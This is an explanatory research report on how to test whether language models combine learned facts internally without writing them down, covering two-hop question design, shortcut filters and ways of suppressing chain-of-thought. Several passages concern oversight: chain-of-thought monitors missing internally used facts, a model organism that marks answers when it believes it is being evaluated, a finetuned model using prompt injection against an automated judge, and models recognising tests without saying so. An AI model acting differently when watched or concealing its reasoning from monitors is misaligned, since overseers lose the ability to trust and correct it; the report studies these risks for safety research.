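# Testing whether a language model uses a learned fact internally or only by writing it down

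## What it means to use a learned fact without writing it down

A large language model learns facts during training, such as the year a singer was born, and can later use such a fact in two ways. It can write the fact down and then work from what it wrote, or it can answer the question directly, using the fact only in its internal computation. Both ways can produce the same answer, so the answer alone does not show which one the model used. The difference matters for AI safety because one common plan for supervising AI systems is to read what they write before they act, and a supervisor would not see a fact that the model used without writing it down.

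### How a written token becomes input

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are numbers it computes from the current text at each layer and token position. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it produces the next token. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of texts, and experimenters use it to teach a model a new fact.

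A learned fact comes from training and is stored in the model's weights. A fact in the prompt is only in the context window, the text the model can read at one time, and does not change the weights. It is gone by the next call, a drawback that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists under forgetfulness. Models also treat the two kinds of fact differently, so a fact in the prompt is a poor substitute for a learned one. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted the answers that acted on a fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the unmodified model gave such answers about 9% of the time. When it did go along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

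Written reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, is text that a model produces before its answer, using the same forward passes as any other text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how each pass adds a token to the sequence, and the whole sequence then becomes the input for the next pass. If the model writes "She was born in 1989," the year is part of the input from the next token on, as if the user had typed it, so the model can read the year instead of having to recall it.

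Writing the year down also lets the model do more sequential computation. Inside the network, information flows from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that it can return to lower layers only through a written token. If the model works out "1989" in its upper layers, the lower layers can use the result only after the model writes it. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel, but the number of layers, and so the number of sequential steps, stays the same.

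Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that can occur in one pass, between one readable token and the next. The bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model they treated and 11,662 for the largest. These are limits on what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less. But they don't rule out looking up a fact or two and acting on the result within one pass, so experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

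### Out-of-context reasoning

This ability is usually called out-of-context reasoning, a term from work by Owain Evans and others. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window. In the standard example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. When told to answer immediately, it replies "Camilo José Cela", which counts as out-of-context reasoning because the model presumably combined two separate facts in its forward pass. When allowed to write out its steps, it uses ordinary in-context reasoning, stating that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize in 1989 before giving the same answer.

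(Cela's name takes several tokens and so several forward passes. But the very first of them already has to be right, and at that point the model has written nothing about 1989.)

Evans's definition allows the unwritten reasoning to happen either in the forward pass, when the question arrives, or earlier, during training. A 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, explains the difference more clearly. Suppose separate training documents teach a model that A is true, that A implies B and that B implies C, and someone then asks whether C is true. The model might retrieve the three premises from memory one after another and combine them when asked. Or training might already have combined them, so that the model only has to retrieve "C is true". Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred premises one after another. If it immediately gave the correct answer to a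 question that depended on that many, it would be more plausible that training had already combined them.

The conclusion can also be a behavior rather than a statement, as when a model trained only on descriptions of a chatbot answers as that chatbot would.

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead emphasize that the model sees the premises in training and never in the prompt. That condition alone doesn't specify whether the model may write the premises out before it answers. This report needs that distinction, so it always uses "out-of-context" to mean that the model has not written the reasoning steps down.

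### Four routes to a right answer

Suppose experimenters finetune a model on documents that say an invented composer, Maarja Tammerand, was born in Tartu. The model already knows from its original training that Tartu is in Estonia. When the experimenters ask which country she was born in, it answers "Estonia". The model could have reached that answer in at least four ways, which lead to different results when the experimenters prevent it from reasoning in writing.

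The model may use the fact internally, retrieving "Tartu" during the forward pass, going on from there to "Estonia", and writing only the country. If so, it should stay accurate when it has to answer immediately, provided the question has few enough steps for one pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested this with questions that chain together facts models already know, such as who won a certain Nobel Prize in the year (1900 plus the atomic number of technetium). Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step and 34% of the three-step questions correctly with the help of filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300 that allowed more computation but added no relevant content. Every model was at or near chance on four steps. Because Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini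 3 Pro's reasoning, Greenblatt marked any response returned with reasoning as wrong, but saw a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. Facts taught by finetuning seem harder to use internally. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that models could combine one synthetic fact with one natural fact, as the Tammerand question requires, but failed to combine two synthetic facts.

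The model may instead write the fact and read it back. Once "Tammerand was born in Tartu" is in its context, the rest is easy. In that case, accuracy without written reasoning should drop to whatever the model could reach by guessing. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved that when a model's written reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on its content, accuracy can be no better than a fixed number of passes could achieve. They trained small models to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, where each step builds on the one before. The models solved every length with their reasoning and fell to chance when it was erased. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points. But these tasks require many steps in sequence, while a question about one composer requires two. The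 theorem therefore does not imply that a model must fail such a question, and a failure would need another explanation.

A third way to reach the answer is to retrieve a stored conclusion. One of the finetuning documents may have called Tammerand an Estonian composer, or training on "born in Tartu" may have tied her name to Estonia even though no document did. In both cases the model retrieves the country directly, without using the birthplace when it answers, so removing written reasoning doesn't lower its accuracy. Evans would count the second case as out-of-context reasoning, because the link formed during training, and the first as mere recall of a memorised sentence. The answer looks the same either way, and Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure which case they are looking at. Evans judges the Taylor Swift question "probably not memorized", since few texts would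 pair her with a Spanish novelist.

Finally, the prompt may contain a cue to the answer. "Maarja Tammerand" sounds Estonian, and a model that has never seen the documents might well say "Estonia" from the name alone. Removing either the written reasoning or the finetuning would then change little. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the model guesses an answer because it is frequent.

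Cues and learned facts can also work together, which makes them harder to separate. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on documents about an invented family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. The finetuned model then put § in 90.8% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in none of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When a system prompt identified it as one of the invented models, it put § in 5% of its answers to the harmful requests. When the prompt also stated that this was an evaluation, it did so in 94.3%. The model had learned the rule about § in training, but applied it in response to cues in the prompt.

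### Crossing training with written reasoning

In the basic experiment, experimenters test a model trained on the fact and one not trained on it, each with and without written reasoning, which gives four measurements. For the Tammerand question, each route on its own would give the following pattern, where "guess" means the rate a model reaches without the fact.

| Route | Trained, reasoning allowed | Trained, no reasoning | Untrained, reasoning allowed | Untrained, no reasoning |
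|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | right | right | guess | guess |
| Writing the fact and reading it back | right | guess | guess | guess |
| Conclusion stored by the finetuning | right | right | guess | guess |
| Cue in the prompt | right | right | right | right |

Testing the model without the finetuning helps detect whether the result comes from cues in the prompt or from conclusions the model had stored before the experiment. This comparison can make even a small effect worth reporting. In one preliminary experiment from Evans's 2023 talk, a Llama model had to write film reviews that would score well with an automated judge. Some copies had first been finetuned on texts explaining that a prompt injection, a passage that hijacks the judging model, earns a high score. Those copies used the trick in 4% of reviews. That rate would be hard to interpret by itself, but the model without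 the finetuning never used the trick, and neither did the finetuned model when the prompt said that a human would judge.

Real results are usually less clear-cut than those in the table. Suppose the trained model gets 90% of a set of questions right with written reasoning and 40% without, while the untrained model gets 10% either way. Training on the facts has added 80 points with written reasoning and 30 without. The 50-point difference depends on the writing in some way, but not necessarily on stating the fact, because written reasoning also gives the model more computation and a chance to recall related information.

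The 30 points could come from internal use or from a conclusion stored by the finetuning, since both predict that the trained model succeeds at once and the untrained one does not. More data in these four cells will not separate them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, make the general point that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish memorised knowledge from reasoning. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, according to how much the model has to transform what it recalls, and that seems right for this case too. Greenblatt's scores fall from two steps to four, which is some evidence that the model combines facts when it is asked, since a stored answer takes no longer to retrieve when the question is longer. But longer chains are also less likely to have a stored answer. In the 2023 talk, Evans suggested testing this more directly by training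 one model on the premises and the conclusion and another on the premises alone, then checking whether the two behave alike and represent the conclusion alike internally.

A low score is also ambiguous. If the trained model fails without written reasoning, it may not have retrieved the birthplace, or it may have retrieved it but failed to use it. The trained model also differs from the untrained one in more than its knowledge of the fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning on documents about a single false fact weakened a model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. A model finetuned on similar documents about another composer would be a fairer comparison than one with no finetuning.

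### What a reader of the reasoning can miss

If a model could use a fact only by writing it down, anyone reading its reasoning would have a good chance of seeing that fact, including a fact about how its developers train or test it. Evans concluded in 2023 that if out-of-context reasoning turned out to be weak, a monitor could stop a harmful plan as soon as the model began to spell it out. If models can use such facts internally, innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model has no harmful plan. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model needs to think in writing from tasks for which it merely tends to, and a monitor can firmly rely on the written reasoning only when the model needs it.

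A model may mention being tested less often even as it gets better at identifying tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6. When testers asked after an interaction, the rate at which the model identified evaluations rose from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two versions. The rate at which it mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The rate of spontaneous mentions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model recognises a test, and Donnelly and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The comparison doesn't prove that the newer model recognised the tests during the interaction without mentioning it, because the testers' question may itself have prompted the recognition.

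How worrying this is depends on how much reasoning the dangerous behaviour requires. A model probably has to write down part of a long plan to evade detection, because of the depth limits described above. But to behave well whenever it is tested, a model may only need to recall one fact about what its tests look like and compare it with the prompt, which it could do within a forward pass.

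## Choosing facts and questions that rule out shortcuts

Most experiments on internal use ask two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. The question about Maarja Tammerand's country of birth is an example. It starts from Tammerand, the head entity, and leaves out Tartu, the bridge entity that links the two facts. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using the fact under test, such as recalling a stored conclusion or following a cue in the prompt. Shortcuts work without written reasoning, so experimenters have to rule them out when they choose the facts and write the questions.

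### How a right answer can bypass the fact

One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that uses both facts goes from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. Another model might have memorised the answer from a trivia page, or seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together in so many documents that her name makes the country a likely answer to almost any question about her. A model relying on this association is right by luck, and would probably give the same answer for an American actor born in 1980, when the Games were in Moscow. A model might even ignore Johansson and complete the words "hosted in the country of" with whichever country most often follows them.

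Part of a name can be enough to allow a shortcut, as with Tammerand's. "University of Washington" suggests the United States, so a model needs only one fact to answer a question about the national anthem.

Earlier question sets often allowed such shortcuts. Yang and colleagues looked at Compositional Celebrities, a widely used set of two-hop questions about famous people, and searched one public training corpus for documents that contain both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, including every question about the capital of a celebrity's country. When such a document exists, a model may still have answered without the shortcut, but a correct answer is poor evidence that it did.

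### Filtering questions about natural facts

A natural fact is a fact about the real world that a model learned in its original training. Experimenters can't control which documents the model learned it from, and for most models they can't inspect those documents either. Yang and colleagues therefore started with a very large pool of questions and discarded most of them.

They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only the kinds that people rarely write about together, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. They dropped questions that a more direct fact would also answer, as Johansson's nationality does in the Olympics example. Because some names reveal the country, they asked two older models to guess it from the name of the person or university alone, and discarded every case that either model got right. They kept Natalie Portman,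 who was born in Israel, because neither model guessed that from her name.

About 100,000 questions remained. Yang and colleagues then searched six public training corpora containing roughly 4.8 billion distinct documents, and removed every question whose head entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. That left about 32,000. After thinning out the questions whose intermediate answer was a year, which outnumbered all others, they had 7,232.

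Two more filters depend on the model being tested. A question doesn't count if the model answers it correctly both as written and when the prompt says only "the person" instead of the name, because the model may have guessed. Guessable questions that the model got wrong still count as failures, so the score is probably a little low. Yang and colleagues also excluded responses that listed several candidates or mentioned the bridge entity before the answer. The final score is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right, counting only those for which it knows both single facts.

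They tested 41 models. Without writing out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o 7.6%, whereas GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write its reasoning out. Scores varied widely with the type of bridge entity. The two models scored 82.6% and 84.5% when it was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Their averages are close to their scores for years because the filters left 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge entity and only 166 with a country.

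To measure the filters' effect, Yang and colleagues built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but none of the precautions. The average score across models was about three times as high on this set. Someone using only the unfiltered set would conclude that models combine facts internally far more often than the filtered set supports.

The high scores for countries might still come from documents outside the six corpora. Yang and colleagues checked this by also removing questions whose head entity and answer appear together on any page that Google Search could find. For the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by only 3% of its value on average. They could check OLMo 7B more directly because its developers publish its training text in order. Among 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and wasn't likely to be guessing, it answered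 13 correctly at some point in training, although the head entity and the answer had never shared a training sequence. For 12 of the 13, it did so only after learning both single facts. The count is generous because a correct answer at any of the 557 snapshots they tested was enough. Still, we would expect the model to learn the single facts first if its answers depended on them.

These filters work well against conclusions that a document states or suggests, but they can't exclude a link that the model formed during training without any document containing both names. They also don't explain why countries work so much better than years. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, but they didn't test this.

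### Two invented facts in separate documents

Invented facts remove the need to search billions of documents, because no document from the original training can mention them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, teaching invented facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The facts came in triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The odd names are deliberate. Each is a single token for Llama 3, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. Every triplet gives four kinds of question:

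- Who is Russ married to?
- In which city was Hay born?
- In which city was Russ's spouse born, with the steps written out?
- In which city was Russ's spouse born, with the answer given immediately?

Balesni and colleagues made 693 triplets and split them into two groups. For 450 of them, the training data contained all four kinds of question, to show the model how to answer two-hop questions and encourage it to learn a general method. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question, there were 68,580 training examples. The two facts of a triplet were always in separate examples.

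After training, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the 243 new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, though GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, perhaps because of how OpenAI's finetuning service works. When they had to answer immediately, all four models scored at chance.

Accuracy can miss partial knowledge, because a model might give the right city a slightly higher probability and still name another one. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They compared it with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. If a model had linked Russ to the right city even weakly, the loss should have been lower on the true answers. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

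So the models had the facts and could combine them in writing, but they showed no sign of combining them internally. The 450 worked examples didn't help either. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama again without the written-out steps, and then on single facts alone, and its immediate answers stayed at chance both times.

### Two attempts at a repair

One possible cause is the order of the layers. If the model stores Russ's marriage in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, it retrieves "Hay" after it has already passed the layer that stores his birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should have been around 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, with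 all other layers frozen. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

They also tried to teach the first step directly. While the model read a two-hop question, an additional training signal rewarded it for representing the bridge entity in its layer 10 activations, at the last token of the phrase describing that entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its accuracy without written reasoning didn't improve. Because the model never learned to represent the bridge entity for new questions, the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have been enough to improve accuracy. The signal also didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity to look up the second fact.

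### Facts that share a document or a prompt

In a third experiment, Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a triplet into the same training document, one after the other, and changed nothing else. Llama could now answer some of the new two-hop questions immediately. It also succeeded without finetuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with ten unrelated triplets.

Success after same-document training doesn't necessarily show that the model combined the facts, because the experimenters' documents can introduce the co-occurrence shortcut. If "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same short text every time, the model can learn to associate the two directly and answer without using Hay or the marriage. Balesni and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

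They made the association harder to learn by placing other material between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others lowered it to chance, although the loss was still better than for random answers. That better loss doesn't establish two-step reasoning, because a model could achieve it by associating every name with every city in the same document. In a document about four couples, such a model would pick the right city a quarter of the time, far more often than if it guessed among all the cities in the data. A fair baseline would be a random choice among the cities in the same document.

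Facts given in the prompt are even less useful for this purpose, because the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. The experiment shows only that the model can combine two facts within a forward pass.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The fourth experiment combines an invented first fact with a natural second one. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) had already used this design in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They finetuned models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the models could then output that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Their tests covered only one kind of bridge entity, so Balesni and colleagues extended the design to many kinds.

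One experiment used 17 small datasets, each with about 20 sentences connecting fictional people to real things. In one dataset, each person has a favourite programming language, and Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's is Scala. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on these sentences alone, with no examples of two-hop questions, then asked it who created her favourite language or when it was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers.

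The model scored 20%, and it could hardly have scored much above 65% because it often didn't know the second fact. This result is much stronger evidence of internal use than a higher score on natural facts would be. No text from the original training can connect an invented person with Martin Odersky, who created Scala, and the finetuning sentences connect her only with Scala. Popular answers can't explain the result either, because a model that always named the most famous programmer would do just as well on the shuffled answers. So the model must have used what it learned about her without writing "Scala".

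Balesni and colleagues go further and say that no shortcut could produce a score above chance in this experiment, which is slightly too strong. Another of their datasets gives Finland as the same fictional woman's country of birth, and her surname, Virtanen, is very common there. A model could guess Finland from the name without any finetuning. Yang and colleagues filtered out questions that could be guessed this way. Shuffling the answers doesn't catch the problem, since the clue belongs to the individual name, but asking the model the same questions before finetuning would. The questions about programming languages contain no such clue, so the problem affects only part of the evidence.

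As in the Tammerand example, the finetuning may also have tied her name directly to things associated with Scala, so that the model no longer had to combine two facts when asked. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found signs of this. They finetuned existing language models on single natural facts and then gave them prompts with the first step missing, such as one saying that a novel "was born in the city of" without mentioning its author. For two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, the finetuning had also made the right city more probable after these broken prompts. This suggests a direct link from the novel to the city, though a model might also have filled in the missing author. Either way, the model used the invented fact without writing it down, but a right answer alone doesn't show that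 it reasoned in two steps when asked.

### Why the bridge entity may fail to carry over

Balesni and colleagues suggest an explanation for the failure with two invented facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't require the internal representation that leads the model to output "Hay" to resemble the one it computes when it reads "Hay". A two-hop question needs both representations, because the first lookup ends with the output form and the second can start only from the input form.

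The problem may be that the second lookup can't use the result of the first. Written reasoning would solve this, because once the model has written "Hay", it gets the name back as input. Training on both facts in one document would avoid the problem, because the model can learn to go directly from Russ to Showing. The explanation also fits the failure of the layer experiment, where putting the facts in the right order didn't help.

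This account doesn't obviously explain why an invented fact combines with a natural one, which Balesni and colleagues say surprised them. Their preliminary experiments had ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the paraphrases as causes of the difference. The reason may be that the model saw "Scala" so often in its original training, both as an answer and as a subject, that the two forms already match, while the invented Hay has appeared in only a few sentence types. Lin and colleagues later found some support for the general account in small models, which began to answer new two-hop questions once they were also trained to repeat each bridge entity.

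### Invented, natural or mixed facts

For a new experiment, the choice of facts depends mostly on whether a false positive or a false negative would be worse. A success with two invented facts is very convincing, but a failure may be due more to the finetuning than to the model. Natural facts are the only option for a model you can't finetune, and they test how it uses knowledge from ordinary training. But a success with them is convincing only to the extent that the filters rule out shortcuts.

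The filters in recent work vary a lot. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, on chains of Wikidata facts, after confirming that each model knew every fact in the chain. Without written reasoning, the models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, and at most 12% once a chain had four or more facts. They answered every two-hop question when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names. The study removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring items, but it didn't search training text. One sample question is what year the director of *Jaws* was born. Wikidata may have no direct link between the film and 1946, but plenty of web pages about Spielberg mention both. The scores are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often these models combine facts internally. Greenblatt's questions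 about natural facts, such as the one on technetium, similarly rely on joining facts that few texts would join.

Mixed facts are usually the best compromise. The invented fact prevents the model from relying on a memorised conclusion, and the natural fact provides a bridge entity the model already knows well. The invented fact should normally come first. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), models trained from scratch could often use a fact as the first step of a two-hop question even if training had never combined it with another, but they consistently failed to use such a fact as the second step. The reverse order would therefore make the test harder to pass and a failure harder to interpret.

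The two facts should be in separate documents, or we can't tell whether the model combined them or just associated two names. Training on both facts in the same document is still a useful control, because if a model fails even then, something is probably wrong with the training or the prompt.

### Checking each single fact first

A model can't combine two facts unless it knows both, so each fact needs its own question, and the main score should count only the cases where the model gets both right. Balesni and colleagues tested single facts with the same questions they had used in training, which a model could answer by memorising the wording. But their models also scored high on new questions when they reasoned in writing, and a model that had only memorised sentences couldn't have done that. An experiment without a written-reasoning condition should test single facts in new wording.

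The direction of the question matters too, because models that learn "A is B" often can't answer from B to A, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" may fail a question about Hay's spouse for this reason alone.

A model may recall a fact reliably but be unable to infer anything from it, so correct recall does not prove that the fact is ready for use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, from which a model infers further ones, from inert facts, which it can only recall. How well a fact could be read linearly before the finetuning predicted such inferences better than recall did. These inferences were statistical, such as extending what is true of one city to another, so the result may not hold for two-hop questions.

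### What to hold out of training

If training includes any two-hop questions, the test questions have to differ from them, and the kind of difference matters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) works out which differences matter for three ways a model might answer. The model might memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately, store each fact twice, with one copy for the first step and another in later layers for the second, or store each fact once and use it in either step. In all three cases, the model also learns every fact as a single-hop question.

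| Missing from the two-hop training questions | Memorised answers | Two copies of each fact | One reusable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right | right | right |
| This combination of two facts | guess | right | right |
| One of the facts, in the position the test needs | guess | guess | right |

Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on up to 250,000 fictional profiles and left out seven parts of the questions, one at a time. Without written reasoning, the results always fitted the two-copy pattern, but with it, the models seemed to need only one copy.

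The test by Balesni and colleagues belongs in the bottom row, since the facts about the 243 triplets appeared in no two-hop training question. This is the strictest version, so the models' failure doesn't show whether they would have passed the middle one. Their mixed experiment doesn't fit the table neatly. The invented facts had never been the first step of a two-hop question either, yet the model could use some of them. Results from small transformers trained only on such questions may not apply to a model trained on much of the web.

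A looser split can mislead badly. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while for the other group it contained only single facts. The researchers then finetuned the models on questions about most of the first group. With the best mix of training text, the models correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about the remaining people in that group. For the second group, they correctly answered about 1%, although they got 82% of the single facts right. An experimenter who held out only questions, not people, would have reported 76% and mistaken it for a general ability to combine facts.

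### Chance level for each type of question

The chance level depends on the type of question, so a single figure for a whole experiment can be badly wrong. If 12 of 20 invented people come from European cities and the question asks for the continent, a model that always says "Europe" scores 60% without using any fact about them. If the question asks for the release year of a programming language, always giving the most common answer would score very low.

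Shuffling the correct answers provides a baseline for both cases. The experimenter keeps the model's answers, shuffles the correct answers among questions of the same type, and scores again. The model that always says "Europe" still gets 60%, so its advantage over chance is zero, while a model that uses the birth cities scores lower after the shuffle. If answers were shuffled across types, a model could beat the baseline just by giving a year when the question asks for one.

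Results should also be kept separate by type of bridge entity and type of answer. In the mixed experiment, accuracy varied substantially with both, so Yang and colleagues would have reported a much higher average if their filters had left more countries than years.

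## Removing written reasoning and checking that it is gone

Even with well-chosen questions, an experiment on internal use needs a no-reasoning condition, in which the model must answer at once instead of writing out its steps first. This can be hard to set up, because many recent models reason in writing even when the prompt tells them not to.

### Making the model answer at once

The simplest method is to instruct the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. This can be tried with any model, but the model may not comply. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems and instructed them in the system prompt to give "just the number". Some models still worked through the problem in writing, particularly when it was hard.

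Worked examples are more reliable. The experimenter puts several other questions before the real one, each followed directly by its answer, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Greenblatt used ten examples for most models and twenty for Gemini, because Gemini reasoned much less often with twenty. The examples must not mention the facts under test. Examples can change accuracy a great deal, so scores with different numbers of them aren't comparable. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got none of Baherwani and colleagues' four-digit multiplications right without examples and 90.6% right with ten.

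Many providers offer a switch that turns off a model's separate reasoning field, though some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, don't have one. With the field off, the model can still reason in its visible reply. Experimenters can get the same effect by hand with open models. For example, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, began each reply of the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 with an empty reasoning section that was already closed.

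A stricter method is to start the model's reply for it, usually with "Answer:", and let it continue from there. The model can still write a whole sentence, or give one answer and then correct it, so only what directly follows the opening should count. An unfamiliar opening may also confuse the model and lower its score. The main obstacle is that some providers don't allow this method. Three of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, could not be tested this way.

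If the answer has to be a single token, the model cannot write a fact before it. Balesni and colleagues chose city names like "Showing" for this reason. Multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers do the same for longer names, but they put the right answer in the prompt, where the model may recognise a country it could not have recalled. With four options, a guess is also right a quarter of the time. The model must also match its answer to a letter, which adds a step that can go wrong. A cap on the length of the reply is less strict. Greenblatt allowed Gemini 20 tokens, which rules out long reasoning but leaves room for "born in Tartu, so Estonia".

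The strictest method is not to let the model write at all. Experimenters give it the text up to the answer and read the probability it assigns to each possible next token. This requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives. It also measures something slightly different from accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted digits of pi before the answer, the log-probability Qwen3-235B assigned to the right answers rose by an average of 0.33, but its accuracy went from 70.3% to 69.8%. A rise in probability can be evidence that the model knows something about the fact, but it doesn't mean that the model would give the right answer.

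### How reasoning still gets through

Suppose the model replies, "Maarja Tammerand, who was born in Tartu, came from Estonia." A program that searches the reply for "Estonia" marks this as right, even though the model wrote the birthplace before it named the country. The reply "Estonia, because she was born in Tartu" would not have this problem, since the fact comes after the answer. Greenblatt accepted an answer only if it came first in the reply or followed one of a few stock openings, such as "the answer is", which the models almost never used.

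Answers of several tokens are a subtler problem, because the model can read the earlier tokens while it produces the later ones. For example, the product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and the model can use the first digits when it works out the last. With facts, the problem arises mostly when answers begin with an uninformative word. If the right answer is "University of Tartu", the model can write "University of" before it chooses between Tartu and Helsinki. It hasn't written the fact, but it may not have had the answer when it began. Questions whose possible answers differ in their first token avoid this problem.

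The same problem affects probabilities. When a program scores the whole name "Camilo José Cela", it gives the model the correct earlier tokens before scoring each new one. A high probability for "Cela" after "Camilo José" is not evidence that the model connected Taylor Swift with 1989. Experimenters should compare the candidates' probabilities at the first token where the names differ.

Finally, a provider may run reasoning that it does not return, so the experimenter sees an answer with an empty reasoning field. Many providers report how many reasoning tokens a request used, but the experimenter has to trust that a count of zero is accurate. Some independent evidence comes from control questions that the model answers easily when it reasons in writing but should not be able to answer otherwise. If the model does well on them with reasoning supposedly off, it is probably still writing reasoning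 that the provider does not return.

### Measuring the leak rate

Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a count as filler and then immediately solve an arithmetic problem. The model still reasoned in writing in 61.1% of its outputs. When they wrote the start of its answer for it, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

The leaked reasoning also distorted the score. After Baherwani and colleagues discarded the outputs that contained reasoning, Opus 4.5 appeared to get 67.4% of the problems right. When the answer was started for it, there was almost nothing to discard, and it got 57% to 58%. The 67.4% figure is too high because the model tends to reason on hard problems, so discarding those outputs leaves an easier set. Counting all the discarded outputs as wrong would have given about 26%, which is much too low.

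Opus 4.6, which doesn't let users write the start of its reply, reasoned in 90.4% and 68.2% of outputs in two configurations when it was supposed to write filler. This affects the study's largest gain, a rise in Opus 4.6's arithmetic score from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. The next largest gain for any model was 11.2 points. Because Opus 4.6 reasoned in roughly nine out of ten outputs, the 91.7% describes only a small and probably easy remainder. Baherwani and colleagues note that this selection effect could have influenced the result, and it is hard to say how much of the 30-point gain would remain without it.

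A reasonable checking procedure would be:

1. Save every reply in full, with any reasoning field and the reported number of reasoning tokens.
2. Count a leak whenever anything except a stock opening comes before the answer. Read a sample by hand, because a search for "Tartu" will miss "Estonia's second city".
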